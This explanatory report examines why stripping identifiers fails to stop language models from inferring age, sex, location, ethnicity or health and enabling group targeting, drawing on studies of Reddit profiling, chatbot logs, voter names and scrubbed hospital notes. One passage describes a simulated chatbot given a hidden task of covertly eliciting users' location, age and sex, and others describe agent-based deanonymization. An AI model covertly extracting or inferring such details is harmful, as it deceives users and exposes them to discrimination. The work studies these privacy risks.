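# Why removing identifiers does not stop language models from targeting groups

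## Identifiers, attributes and segments

De-identification is the removal or masking of details that point to a particular person, such as a name, an address or an account number. Organisations do it before publishing or sharing data, and can also do it before giving text to a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The aim is to stop anyone from learning whose data it is. This does not necessarily stop a company from treating people differently because they are old, poor or ill.

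In an invented example, a customer writes to her insurance company, and software removes her name, address and policy number before a language model receives the rest: "I have been with you since my husband retired, nineteen years ago now. Since the second stroke I can't drive to the branch. The pension comes on the 28th and the heating took most of the last one. Could I pay this month's premium late?" A stranger could not identify her from those words, but the model can infer that she is probably past seventy, seriously ill and short of money. Suppose the insurer lets customers pay late through either a free extension or an instalment plan with $100 in fees, and it steers customers like her to the plan because they rarely shop around. The model then offers her the plan, although nobody involved knows who she is.

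The software removed identifiers, which are details that each point to one person on their own. A quasi-identifier singles a person out only in combination with other information. In *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (1998), Samarati and Sweeney illustrated this with a city voter list that had cost twenty dollars. Of its 54,805 voters, 12% had a birth date that no other voter shared. Birth date and sex together were unique for 29%, birth date and five-digit postcode for 69%, and birth date and full postcode for 97%.

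An attribute is a characteristic that many people share, such as age, sex, income, religion or diagnosis. The same fact can be both an identifier and an attribute. A birth date, for example, helps to single someone out and also gives their age. A segment is a set of people whom a company groups by shared attributes or behaviour so that it can treat them alike. A segment label is a short description of that set, such as "women over 65 on low incomes". Group-level targeting means choosing a message, price, offer or decision by segment, as the insurer did.

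### Who, what kind, and how treated

Someone holding the message could ask who wrote it, what kind of person wrote it, and how the company treats people of that kind. De-identification addresses the first question. Samarati and Sweeney said they wanted to hide which person a record refers to while releasing its contents. That was sensible for their purpose, since a heart disease researcher needs the diagnoses but not the names.

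*A-COMPASS* (2026), a paper on the formal theory of anonymity, distinguishes identity disclosure, where someone works out who a record belongs to, from attribute disclosure, where someone learns a sensitive fact about a person. Neither term covers how a company then uses that fact.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in its 2023 guidance on government datasets that some "inference risk" remains as long as de-identified data contain any information. Even when nobody can match a person to a record, the data can improve guesses about that person. According to NIST, de-identification fails its privacy goal if a user of the data learns something about a person because that person's own record is included. NIST treats prediction from a statistical model of the population separately, and group-level targeting mostly relies on such prediction. The insurer's model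 may never have processed any text about this customer before, but it applied patterns learned from other people's writing. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, worries about this feature of language models because ordinary data about others can support sensitive conclusions about a person who disclosed nothing.

### Pseudonymised and anonymised data

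Pseudonymising data means replacing the identifiers with a code and keeping the key somewhere else. Anyone who has the key can link the data back to the person. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* quotes the definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information that the organisation stores separately.

Anonymising data means breaking the link between the data and a person for practical purposes. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a July 2026 draft from the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant in reality, not necessarily zero. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it, so the same file may be personal data when a hospital holds it and anonymous when an independent research institute does.

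If the insurer replaces the writer's name with "Customer 4471" and keeps a list linking codes to names, her message is pseudonymised. If it keeps no list and has no other way to identify her, the message may count as anonymous. Both versions still mention the stroke, the pension and the heating bill.

A pseudonym can even make targeting possible. The EDPB describes websites that send an advertising firm the pages each visitor viewed and a code derived from the settings of the visitor's device, but no names or email addresses. The firm uses the code to follow people across sites, profile them and pick their adverts. The EDPB regards those visitors as identified even without their names, because it defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

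Identification still concerns one person at a time. In another of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both. "The person in a black suit" identifies nobody, while "the person in a black suit walking a dog" identifies that individual. A café owner on that street who wants to charge people in suits more only needs to notice the suits, and doesn't need to identify anyone.

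### Hiding in a crowd

The standard technical safeguard against identifying people through quasi-identifiers is k-anonymity, which Samarati and Sweeney introduced. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times. The data holder achieves this by making values coarser, such as replacing an exact age with a ten-year band, or by omitting some values. Anyone who then compares the table with a voter list finds at least k candidates for each record and cannot tell which is the right one. K-anonymity is now used well beyond hospital files, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining k-anonymity*, traces its use in online advertising, from auctions inside the browser to "clean rooms", where companies compare customer data without handing it over.

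The ten records below are invented, and all the patients are women. The hospital holds the exact ages and postcodes but releases only the last three columns.

| Record | Age (held back) | Postcode (held back) | Age released | Postcode released | Diagnosis released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71 | 7304 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |
| 2 | 78 | 7312 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |
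| 3 | 74 | 7312 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |
| 4 | 70 | 7329 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |
| 5 | 76 | 7304 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |
| 6 | 73 | 7341 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |
| 7 | 79 | 7318 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |
| 8 | 72 | 7329 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |
| 9 | 75 | 7341 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |
| 10 | 77 | 7318 | 70–79 | 73** | Heart failure |

The release is k-anonymous with k = 10. A neighbour who knows that a 74-year-old woman at postcode 7312 is among the patients cannot tell which of the ten matching records is hers, but still learns her diagnosis, because all ten women have heart failure.

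This is the homogeneity problem. The name "homogeneity attack" comes from *ℓ-Diversity*, a 2006 conference paper by Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues, who illustrated the attack with a made-up hospital table in which four indistinguishable patients all had cancer. In the longer journal version, Machanavajjhala and colleagues credit an earlier discussion of the weakness. Øhrn and Ohno-Machado (1999), in *Using Boolean reasoning to anonymize databases*, had already proposed an algorithm that could hide whose record was whose and block certain inferences about sensitive fields.

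A rough calculation in the 2006 paper suggests that the problem is not rare. It assumes 60,000 records in groups of five, and a sensitive attribute with three equally common values that are unrelated to anything else in the table. The chance that all five people in a group share a value is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore be uniform, exposing about 740 people. If anything, this underestimates the problem, because illness is correlated with age and income with postcode.

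Raising k does not remove the problem. *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) points out that k-anonymity places no constraint on the sensitive values inside a group, however large the group is. Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity as a remedy, which requires each group to contain at least ℓ well-represented sensitive values. This would help protect the woman at 7312 from her neighbour, but much less from a seller. If five of the ten women had heart failure and five had diabetes, the table would satisfy the rule with ℓ = 2, and all ten would still be chronically ill women in their seventies. A seller also doesn't need certainty, because good odds are enough for choosing an offer.

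The same limit applies when researchers carry k over from tables to text. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, built a system that estimates how many people fit everything a post discloses. It computes k = n × p, where n is a population and p is the joint probability of the disclosed attributes, allowing for attributes that tend to occur together, such as autism and social anxiety. About 73% of its estimates counted as correct when compared with human annotators' figures, which ranged from 1 to more than 56 million. The estimate is a useful warning for someone about to post, since k = 1 means that a person who knows the circumstances could recognise the writer. A high k means the writer is hard to find, but it does not rule out targeting, because a segment of a million people may interest a seller more than a segment of ten.

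### Three routes to a segment

Group-level targeting can survive de-identification by inference, by proxy or by an openly supplied label.

In attribute inference, a system works out an attribute that the person did not state. For example, the model inferred the policyholder's age from her husband's retirement. De-identification could in principle prevent this too, by removing the cues along with the identifiers, but the message often depends on those cues. If hers left out the stroke and the heating bill, the insurer would not know why she is asking to pay late.

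A proxy is permitted information that stands in for a removed or forbidden attribute because the two are correlated. Suppose an insurer deletes ages from its records but has a rule that customers who call from a landline hear about an instalment plan first. Because landline callers tend to be old, the plan goes mostly to old customers, even though no person or model judges that a customer is old. The insurer may not have intended to target them. Ogbogu cites a 2021 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, that apparently neutral AI systems can produce discriminatory outcomes by race and other protected classes.

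The third possibility requires no inference, because the prompt or the data states the group directly. A marketing department asks the model to write to "women over 65 on low incomes", or a database attaches that label to a customer file that has no name on it. The label contains no identifier, so a filter that looks for identifiers doesn't remove it.

### From label to treatment

A correct guess about someone's age does no harm by itself if nothing depends on it. A short formula joins the guess to the treatment. Say that one label brings treatment worth D more than the other, in money or anything else countable. The system gives that label to a share t of the group in question and to a share f of everyone else. Members of the group then receive D × t on average and everyone else receives D × f, so the average gap between them is

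**D × (t − f)**

For the insurer, D is the $100 in fees, which is a cost to the customer. Suppose the model applies the label "old, ill and short of money" to 80% of the customers who are all three (t = 0.8) and to 10% of the rest (f = 0.1). The group pays an average of $80 per person and the others pay $10, a gap of $100 × (0.8 − 0.1) = $70. The formula assumes that only labelled customers pay the fee and that they all pay the same amount.

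People wrongly labelled as members of the group get the treatment too. A healthy forty-year-old who writes in about her mother's stroke may be put on the instalment plan. The number of such people depends on the size of the group, although the gap does not. If 200 of 1,000 customers belong to the group, the model correctly labels 160 of them as members and wrongly labels 80 other customers as members. If only 50 belong to it, the model labels 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so most of the customers who pay the fee are people the insurer did not mean to target.

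The three routes differ in t and f. An accurate label supplied openly has t = 1 and f = 0, so the gap is the full $100. If 60% of the group and 20% of other customers call from a landline, that proxy has t = 0.6 and f = 0.2, and the gap is $40. When the model relies on inference, removing names can lower t slightly, because a first name often hints at sex, age or ethnicity, but the strong cues in the policyholder's message are elsewhere. No form of de-identification changes D, which the insurer sets. If the insurer gave the free extension to everyone who asked to pay late, D would be zero and there would be no gap, however well the model guessed.

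## Reddit comments with names and places removed

The insurance customer's letter is invented, but *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can infer personal details that real people don't state in what they write online. In its opening example, a commenter complains about an intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne. In a hook turn, drivers turning right first pull over to the left, clear of the tram tracks, and wait for the lights to change. Some junctions in Melbourne require this, and few other cities have the rule. The comment contains no name, place or number, so a filter that looks for identifiers finds nothing to remove.

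### 520 profiles and eight attributes

The comments came from Reddit, a discussion site where most people post under invented usernames. Staab and colleagues sampled 520 profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two members of the team spent about 112 working hours reading the profiles and recording what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

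They also scored each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and from 1 to 5 for how hard it was to find. Hardness 1 meant the writer had stated the attribute outright, as in "I am 19 years old". Hardness 3 meant the reader had to infer it from clues, such as a remark about finishing high school five years earlier. Hardness 4 required a search engine, and hardness 5 required a search engine and considerable effort.

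The team kept the 1,066 labels they were at least quite certain of, and asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for their three best guesses at each. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Larger models did better, with the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% and the largest 66%. GPT-4 did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on income (62.5%), where it had to choose between five bands. It scored 78.3% on age, where guesses within five years counted as correct. The human readers had an advantage over the models because only they could see which subreddit a comment came from.

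GPT-4 processed all the profiles in less than half an hour for about $20. The human labelling would have cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. An investigator interested in one person could always afford human labelling, but it was too expensive for a company that wanted to sort a million customers.

### What masking removed

The team then ran the comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service. They set it to put asterisks in place of anything it recognised, with at least 40% confidence, as a person, place, address, organisation, event, date, age, number or sum of money. It also masked words such as "husband", so it removed many direct statements of attributes as well as identifiers. GPT-4 then guessed again at the five attributes the tool covered: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

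The model's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The table combines the results for all five attributes and groups them by hardness. The label counts are sums of the figures in the paper's breakdown.

| Hardness | Labels | Correct before masking | Correct after masking | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (stated outright) | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
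| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

Overall, masking reduced GPT-4's correct answers from 410 to 274 out of 507, so about two thirds of the correct inferences remained.

The tool masks only certain types of word. If someone writes "I live in Houston", it masks "Houston", which leaves the model little evidence of where they live unless something else in the profile suggests it. The harder attributes depend on slang, habits and life events, which are not among the types the tool masks. One of the paper's sample comments, which the team made up to resemble real ones, complains in Singaporean English about busybodies at food courts. The tool would mask "Malaysia" in it but would probably leave "kaypoh" and "leh", which are enough to place the writer in Singapore.

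Hardness 4 doesn't fit the pattern because those cases often depended on looking up a name, such as that of a local event, and the tool masks event names. The small loss at hardness 5 is weak evidence because there were only 13 labels, of which GPT-4 got nine right before masking and eight after. The decrease in the loss from 41.1 points at hardness 1 to 13.6 at hardness 3 is stronger evidence.

Somewhat surprisingly, GPT-4 still got 43.9% right where the writer had stated the attribute outright. Presumably the tool missed some of these statements, and the remaining comments in other profiles contained further cues.

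### How weak cues add up

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why several vague cues can replace a deleted fact. Suppose that 1 in 100 users of a forum lives in a certain city. Before reading anything, the odds that a given user lives there are 1 to 99. The user then writes a phrase that is 50 times as common among people in that city as among everyone else. The rule says to multiply the odds by 50:

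**1 : 99 × 50 = 50 : 99, or 50/149 ≈ 34%**

A second cue, independent of the first, is 10 times as common there:

**50 : 99 × 10 = 500 : 99, or 500/599 ≈ 83%**

The second cue alone would only have raised the probability from 1% to about 9%.

Suppose the user also names the city, and that doing so is 10,000 times as common among people who live there as among people who don't. If the user gave no other cue, the statement raises the probability that they live there from 1% to 99%, and masking it brings the probability back to 1%. If they also used the two phrases, masking the statement only lowers the probability to 83%. The difference between these two cases is roughly the difference between hardness 1 and hardness 3 in the table.

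Multiplying like this is valid only if the cues are independent both among people in the city and among people elsewhere. Hook turns and trams tend to come up in the same conversations, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence for Melbourne. The calculation also describes how much information the text contains, not what a language model computes internally.

A segment is usually easier to target than a city because any given person is more likely to belong to it. If one customer in five is over 65, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and a single cue that is five times as common among those customers as among younger ones raises the probability to 56%.

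### What the 85.5% measures

The labels record what human readers believed about the writers, who were never asked to confirm them. When two readers labelled the same quarter of the dataset, they agreed on 222 of the 246 attributes that both felt quite certain about, and GPT-4 matched them on 92.7% of those. But people and models can share a stereotype. If both assume that a mechanic is a man, the model's answer counts as correct even when the mechanic is a woman.

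The score also covers only attributes that a careful reader could find. With 520 profiles and eight attributes, there were 4,160 possible labels, and the team was confident of 1,066, or about two per profile. The 85.5% score therefore overstates the chance that GPT-4 can work out any given fact about any given Reddit user. The choice of subreddits adds to this overstatement, because the team used 381 that were likely to reveal personal information, including forums for particular cities, new mothers and retired people.

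A further concern is that a model can often be right about a common attribute without learning anything from the text. Another test in the paper largely addresses this, at least for sex. In a Twitter dataset with equal numbers of men and women, and 100 tweets from each person, GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 1,715 out of 1,900 authors, or 90.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

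### A chatbot that asks questions

The text in these tests had already been written, but Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that draws the information out in conversation. One copy of GPT-4, playing the chatbot, had a public task to be good company and a hidden task to find out where the user lived, and the user's age and sex. It told short made-up stories about itself and asked related questions. Another copy played the user, with an invented profile and an instruction not to reveal those facts.

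Over 224 conversations with 20 simulated users, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time: 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. The figure for sex is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The team used simulated users because testing real people would have raised serious ethical concerns, but simulated users may be more talkative than real ones. Still, the experiment suggests a gap in input de-identification, because a filter can mask the town in one message, but the chatbot can then ask about the weather, the traffic and the local beer to work out where the user lives.

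### Newer models and larger datasets

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) later automated the profiling in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system uses four AI agents that work together to collect a person's posts, draw inferences and tidy up the resulting profile. It produced an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 active Reddit users. Explicit identifiers made up only 0.2% of everything it inferred.

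They also masked the tweets of 220 people with Azure's tool before profiling them. Across six models, including GPT-5, between 82% and 91% of the inferred attributes were correct. GPT-4 judged the inferences about celebrities, which is not ideal, but the team checked those about researchers and doctoral students by hand against their homepages, and the results were similar. These percentages cover only the attributes the system inferred, so they don't measure how many it missed.

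Du and colleagues also compared methods on SynthPAI, a set of comments written by AI-simulated people whose attributes are known. With the simple prompt from the 2023 study, GPT-4 got 69.4% of ages right and GPT-5 got 71.9%. With the team of agents, GPT-5 got 84.8%. On this benchmark, dividing the work among agents improved accuracy more than switching from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used 93,591 comments from 208 real Reddit users who had declared their age and sex in the tag displayed beside their username. The researchers first removed comments that stated either attribute. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still got about 92% of the answers right with a simple prompt. The team's method scored lower, at 84.6%, but it traces each inference to particular comments, which typically made up about 3% of a person's history.

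This suggests a simple defence: deleting the 3%. The researchers tried it on 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly. Deleting the cited comments cut its success rate from 100% to 73.3%, while deleting the same number of random comments cut it to 88.3%. The system still made most of the inferences without the cited comments, because other remarks in a history of several hundred comments can usually reveal the same attributes.

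### Who the models misread

Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran the test closest to chatbot use in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, sex and country. They removed every message that a model flagged as an explicit statement about the writer's demographics, then gave the rest to Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta.

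They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of each group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for sex and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. The country score may be inflated because place names may have remained in the comments. The paper's introduction describes removing place names and other named entities, but its methods section mentions that step only for a separate audit. Writing in Portuguese also made many Brazilians easy to identify.

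Accuracy varied widely between groups. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. The researchers read its explanations and found that it took technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth.

These error rates can go into the formula for the average gap between groups, D × (t − f). For the label "woman", t is 0.50, and the reported precision implies that f is about 0.08. If a company charged people with that label $100 more, women would pay about $42 more than men on average. An offer aimed at people over 45 would have missed all 59 of them. Being missed would not have fully protected them, because the model placed them in other groups and they would have received whatever the company had planned for those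 groups. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports similar trouble with age in six leading models, although it used only three texts, chosen because their style ran against the stereotype for the writer's age.

### When there is little to read

Short texts give much weaker results. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts, averaging 92 characters, from 1,000 Twitter users who had described themselves in a survey. Three models were asked to guess the author's attributes from one post at a time. Anthropic's Claude got race right 79% of the time, but 79% of the authors were white, and it recognised only 17% of the Black authors. It did somewhat better than the base rate on sex (69% against 54%), slightly better on political ideology, and no better on the other attributes. GPT-4o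 Mini and Gemini declined to answer for at least three quarters of the posts, whereas no company's models had refused more than 10.7% of requests in the 2023 study.

The same models still treated the groups differently when they had to recommend posts from the text alone. Authors aged 65 and over were over-represented among the recommended posts by 3.5 percentage points, and Black authors were under-represented by between 1.6 and 2.7 points. Pagan and colleagues trace part of this to a preference for topics such as news, which older users write about more. The subject of a post works as a proxy for the group, so the model treats groups differently even though it can barely predict who belongs to them.

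Automatically transcribed speech falls somewhere in between. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used podcast transcripts from more than 12,500 speakers to test whether models could tell if two passages came from people of the same sex, age group or accent. On sex, the two strongest models had error rates of 38% and 42% when the passages came from different episodes, where chance is 50%. On age, they did little better than chance. Some of that failure may be due to the labels, which software assigned from the recordings. Human listeners agreed with the sex labels 98% of the time but with the age labels only 64% of the time.

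Sellers may not mind such error rates. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) cites earlier research that found that large data brokers, which sell consumer profiles, correctly identified both a person's sex and age band only 24.4% of the time on average. Advertisers evidently buy this data even though it is wrong more often than right. In the paper's own experiment, people rated 48.8% of an AI system's inferences about them as completely accurate, but the two figures cover different kinds of inference and aren't directly comparable.

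### Ethnicity from names

Removing names does take away one cue. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave models the names and counties of registered voters in Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register. Each state's sample contained 2,500 voters from each of four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian), so a model that always gave the same answer would have been right 25% of the time.

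Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right for 83.8% of the Florida sample, and for up to 84.7% with longer reasoning. The usual statistical method, which combines surname with local population make-up, was right for 68.2%. The difference was largest for Black voters in Florida, where Gemini correctly identified 81.7% and the older method 48.8%. First names explain much of this difference, because the older method ignores them. Location added very little, since Gemini scored 82.8% from the full name alone.

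How much a name reveals depends on local naming customs. Among Lebanese voters, Gemini recognised 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. In the Indian state of Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste, it sorted landowners into four official caste categories with 74.0% accuracy. Its accuracy was 57.0% for village leaders in Rajasthan, another Indian state, whose names are less informative.

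Dasanaike's results and Claude's failure to infer race from single posts together suggest that deleting the name from a short message could remove most of what a model can learn about the writer's ethnicity.

### Matching accounts to people

People who post under pseudonyms also rely on nobody being able to connect their accounts to them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how far that still holds in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access then correctly named 226 of them (67%). It gave a wrong name in 25 cases, so about 90% of the names it offered were right.

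In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At a setting where 99% of the proposed matches were correct, their system found 45.1% of the matching accounts, while an older statistical technique found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were probably easier to find than most, because someone who links to their own LinkedIn page is not trying hard to stay anonymous. The system also matched a much smaller share of people who had revealed less. When it used only Reddit users' comments about films, and 90% of its proposed matches had to be correct, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

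The researchers made one attempt to identify people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of the scientists had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine correct but could not confirm them for certain.

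## Hospital notes under the HIPAA Safe Harbor rule

Federal rules set the standard for what to remove from medical records in the United States, whereas the researchers who worked with Reddit comments and ChatGPT logs each decided for themselves. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its Privacy Rule limit what hospitals, doctors and health insurers may do with information about identifiable patients. Those limits no longer apply once the information has been de-identified by one of two approved methods.

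### Eighteen identifiers or an expert's judgement

Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier to remove, set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. The list includes names, email addresses, fingerprints, full-face photographs, and phone, Social Security and medical record numbers. Dates must be reduced to the year, and all ages over 89 become "90 or older". Places smaller than a state must be removed, although the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

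The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. The hospital would have to remove the occupation. But merely knowing that researchers have re-identified patients in similar data does not count as actual knowledge.

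Notes that meet the Safe Harbor checklist can still include the patient's sex, race, diagnosis, medication, type of insurance, year of treatment and any age up to 89.

Under the alternative, Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical training must conclude and document that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical threshold for this risk and requires no particular qualification of the expert. Some experts certify data only for a limited period because computing power and the supply of other data change.

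An expert can consider combinations of facts that the checklist ignores, but still judges whether someone could identify an individual. The records of the ten women with heart failure in the first section's table could pass if the expert thought a group of ten hid each woman's identity well enough.

### What a hospital may do with the notes

Once a hospital de-identifies data by either method, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts how the hospital uses or shares it. The hospital can ask recipients to promise not to re-identify anyone, but it doesn't have to. HIPAA is stricter about "limited data sets", which keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. Hospitals can share those only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and recipients must agree not to identify or contact the patients.

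Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a hospital generally needs a patient's authorisation to sell identifiable health information, but not to sell de-identified information. Under HIPAA, a hospital can therefore sell de-identified notes without asking the patients, and the buyer can use them to train a model that sorts people by health or income.

Hospitals and researchers also use the checklist before sending notes to a language model. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* describes a Chinese project that applied Safe Harbor to psychiatric records and sent them to an outside provider's model. The researchers had no formal data processing agreement with the provider, but their ethics committee approved the arrangement. They checked 500 notes by hand, about 5% of the total, and found and corrected seven possible indirect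 identifiers. At the same rate, the roughly 9,500 unchecked notes would contain about 130 more. Even a note with every identifier removed had to describe the patient's psychiatric symptoms, because the model's task was diagnosis.

### The two paths that scrubbing leaves open

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that removing identifiers under this rule, however thoroughly, cannot separate a clinical note from the patient. They explain why with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second if everything else stayed the same.

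In their graph, arrows run from the patient's identity, which includes facts such as address and occupation, to three kinds of information. One consists of details on the HIPAA list, such as birth date and ZIP code. Another is medical content, and the third is incidental detail, such as a hobby. All three have arrows to the note, because the doctor writes them down. Scrubbing cuts the arrow from the listed details to the note, but two paths still connect the scrubbed note to the patient's ZIP code:

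**scrubbed note ← medical content ← patient → ZIP code**

**scrubbed note ← incidental detail ← patient → ZIP code**

The paper's example is a patient who "is pregnant and loves dressage". With the birth date and ZIP code removed, a reader can still infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area.

The graph shows which facts could be correlated but not how strongly. To measure that, the researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They scrubbed the notes with Philter, a widely used tool that relies mainly on pattern rules and word lists, then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six attributes: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. They trained on 80% of the patients,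 used 10% to choose the best version of each model, and tested on the other 10%, about 17,000 people.

The model beat random guessing on all six attributes, even when trained on only 1,000 notes. It got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time.

### Predicting the patient's borough

The researchers compared how well the model could predict a patient's borough from the diagnosis alone, from the scrubbed note and from the full note. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve). For Brooklyn, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who lives there a higher Brooklyn score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gets 50%, and a perfect model gets 100%. The figures below combine the results for the five boroughs and a sixth category for everywhere else.

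| What the model read | AUC | Points above chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50.00 | 0 |
| Diagnosis alone | 58.57 | 8.57 |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35 | 28.35 |
| Full note | 82.78 | 32.78 |

Scrubbing cost the model 4.43 of its 32.78 points above chance, or about 13.5%.

Most of the signal about where patients live survived scrubbing by all three measures considered here, but the exact share depends on the measure. The 13.5% figure is based on AUC, which is not a linear measure of information. Suppose the model's scores for people inside and outside a borough form two bell curves of equal width. The centres of the curves would be 1.34 standard deviations apart at an AUC of 82.78 and 1.11 apart at an AUC of 78.35, a drop of 17%. The average evidence in a note, measured by the logarithm of the multiplier in Bayes' rule, is proportional to the square of that distance and would drop by 31%.

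The score for full notes is also surprisingly low, given that those notes could contain addresses. Presumably many of them never mention where the patient lives, which would partly explain why scrubbing made little difference.

Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining signal to non-sensitive information, because the scrubbed note scored so much higher than the diagnosis alone. But the whole difference shouldn't be put down to hobbies and habits, since a scrubbed note also contains medications, test results and whatever identifiers Philter missed. The hospital system has three locations, so any trace of where the note was written could help reveal the borough.

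### Finding the group and finding the person

The researchers then used the six predictions to try to identify individual patients. Their simulated attacker had a database of all the patients with their attributes. For each note, the attacker selected everyone who matched the predictions and picked one of them at random. The chance of success is

**chance that the patient is in the matched group × 1 / size of the group**

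For example, if 17% of patients were in their matched groups and each group contained 50 people, the attacker would pick the right patient 0.34% of the time.

The attacker could also hedge by accepting the model's top two or three guesses for an attribute, which makes the group larger but more likely to include the patient. The researchers tried every combination of settings, and the best one succeeded 0.34% of the time. An attacker who ignored the notes and always guessed the most common value of each attribute succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time. Reading the notes therefore made the attack about 37 times as successful, but among 17,000 patients that means about 58 correct picks instead of one or two.

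The result for sex is very different. With 99.7% accuracy and equal numbers of men and women, t − f in the formula for the average gap is about 0.994. A company that charged everyone labelled a woman $100 more would charge women about $99 more than men on average, even though it would have at most a 1 in 294 chance of identifying any particular woman by this method.

The two results also scale differently, because a larger population makes each person harder to find but doesn't make anyone's sex or insurance harder to predict. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to 278 million Americans in urban areas and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. But the six attributes have only 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. Among 17,000 patients that is about three people per combination, and among 278 million it is about 48,000. Even an attacker who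 predicted all six attributes perfectly would have to guess among the people who share them, and would correctly identify an average of one person per combination, or 5,760 in total. More detailed location categories would raise that limit, but the rate at one hospital isn't enough to calculate by how much.

Removing identifiers protects patients by preventing a buyer of their notes from contacting them. The buyer can still learn which words go with which groups and apply those patterns to its own customers. HIPAA also lets a hospital attach a code to each scrubbed note and keep the key that links codes to patients. An outside model could then read a note and return a recommendation for "patient 4471", and that recommendation might vary with the patient's group even though the model's operator never learned the patient's name.

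### How realistic the attack was

BERT has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, while current language models have billions or more. The experiment did not test a modern language model, although the paper's subtitle refers to "the age of LLMs". A stronger model might well find more in the notes. But BERT had up to about 177,000 labelled notes from the same hospital to learn from, which an outsider would struggle to get.

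The figure for sex reflects the rule more than the model's ability, because Safe Harbor doesn't require notes to hide a patient's sex. A note can still say "she", and even without pronouns, a mention of pregnancy or a prostate would reveal it.

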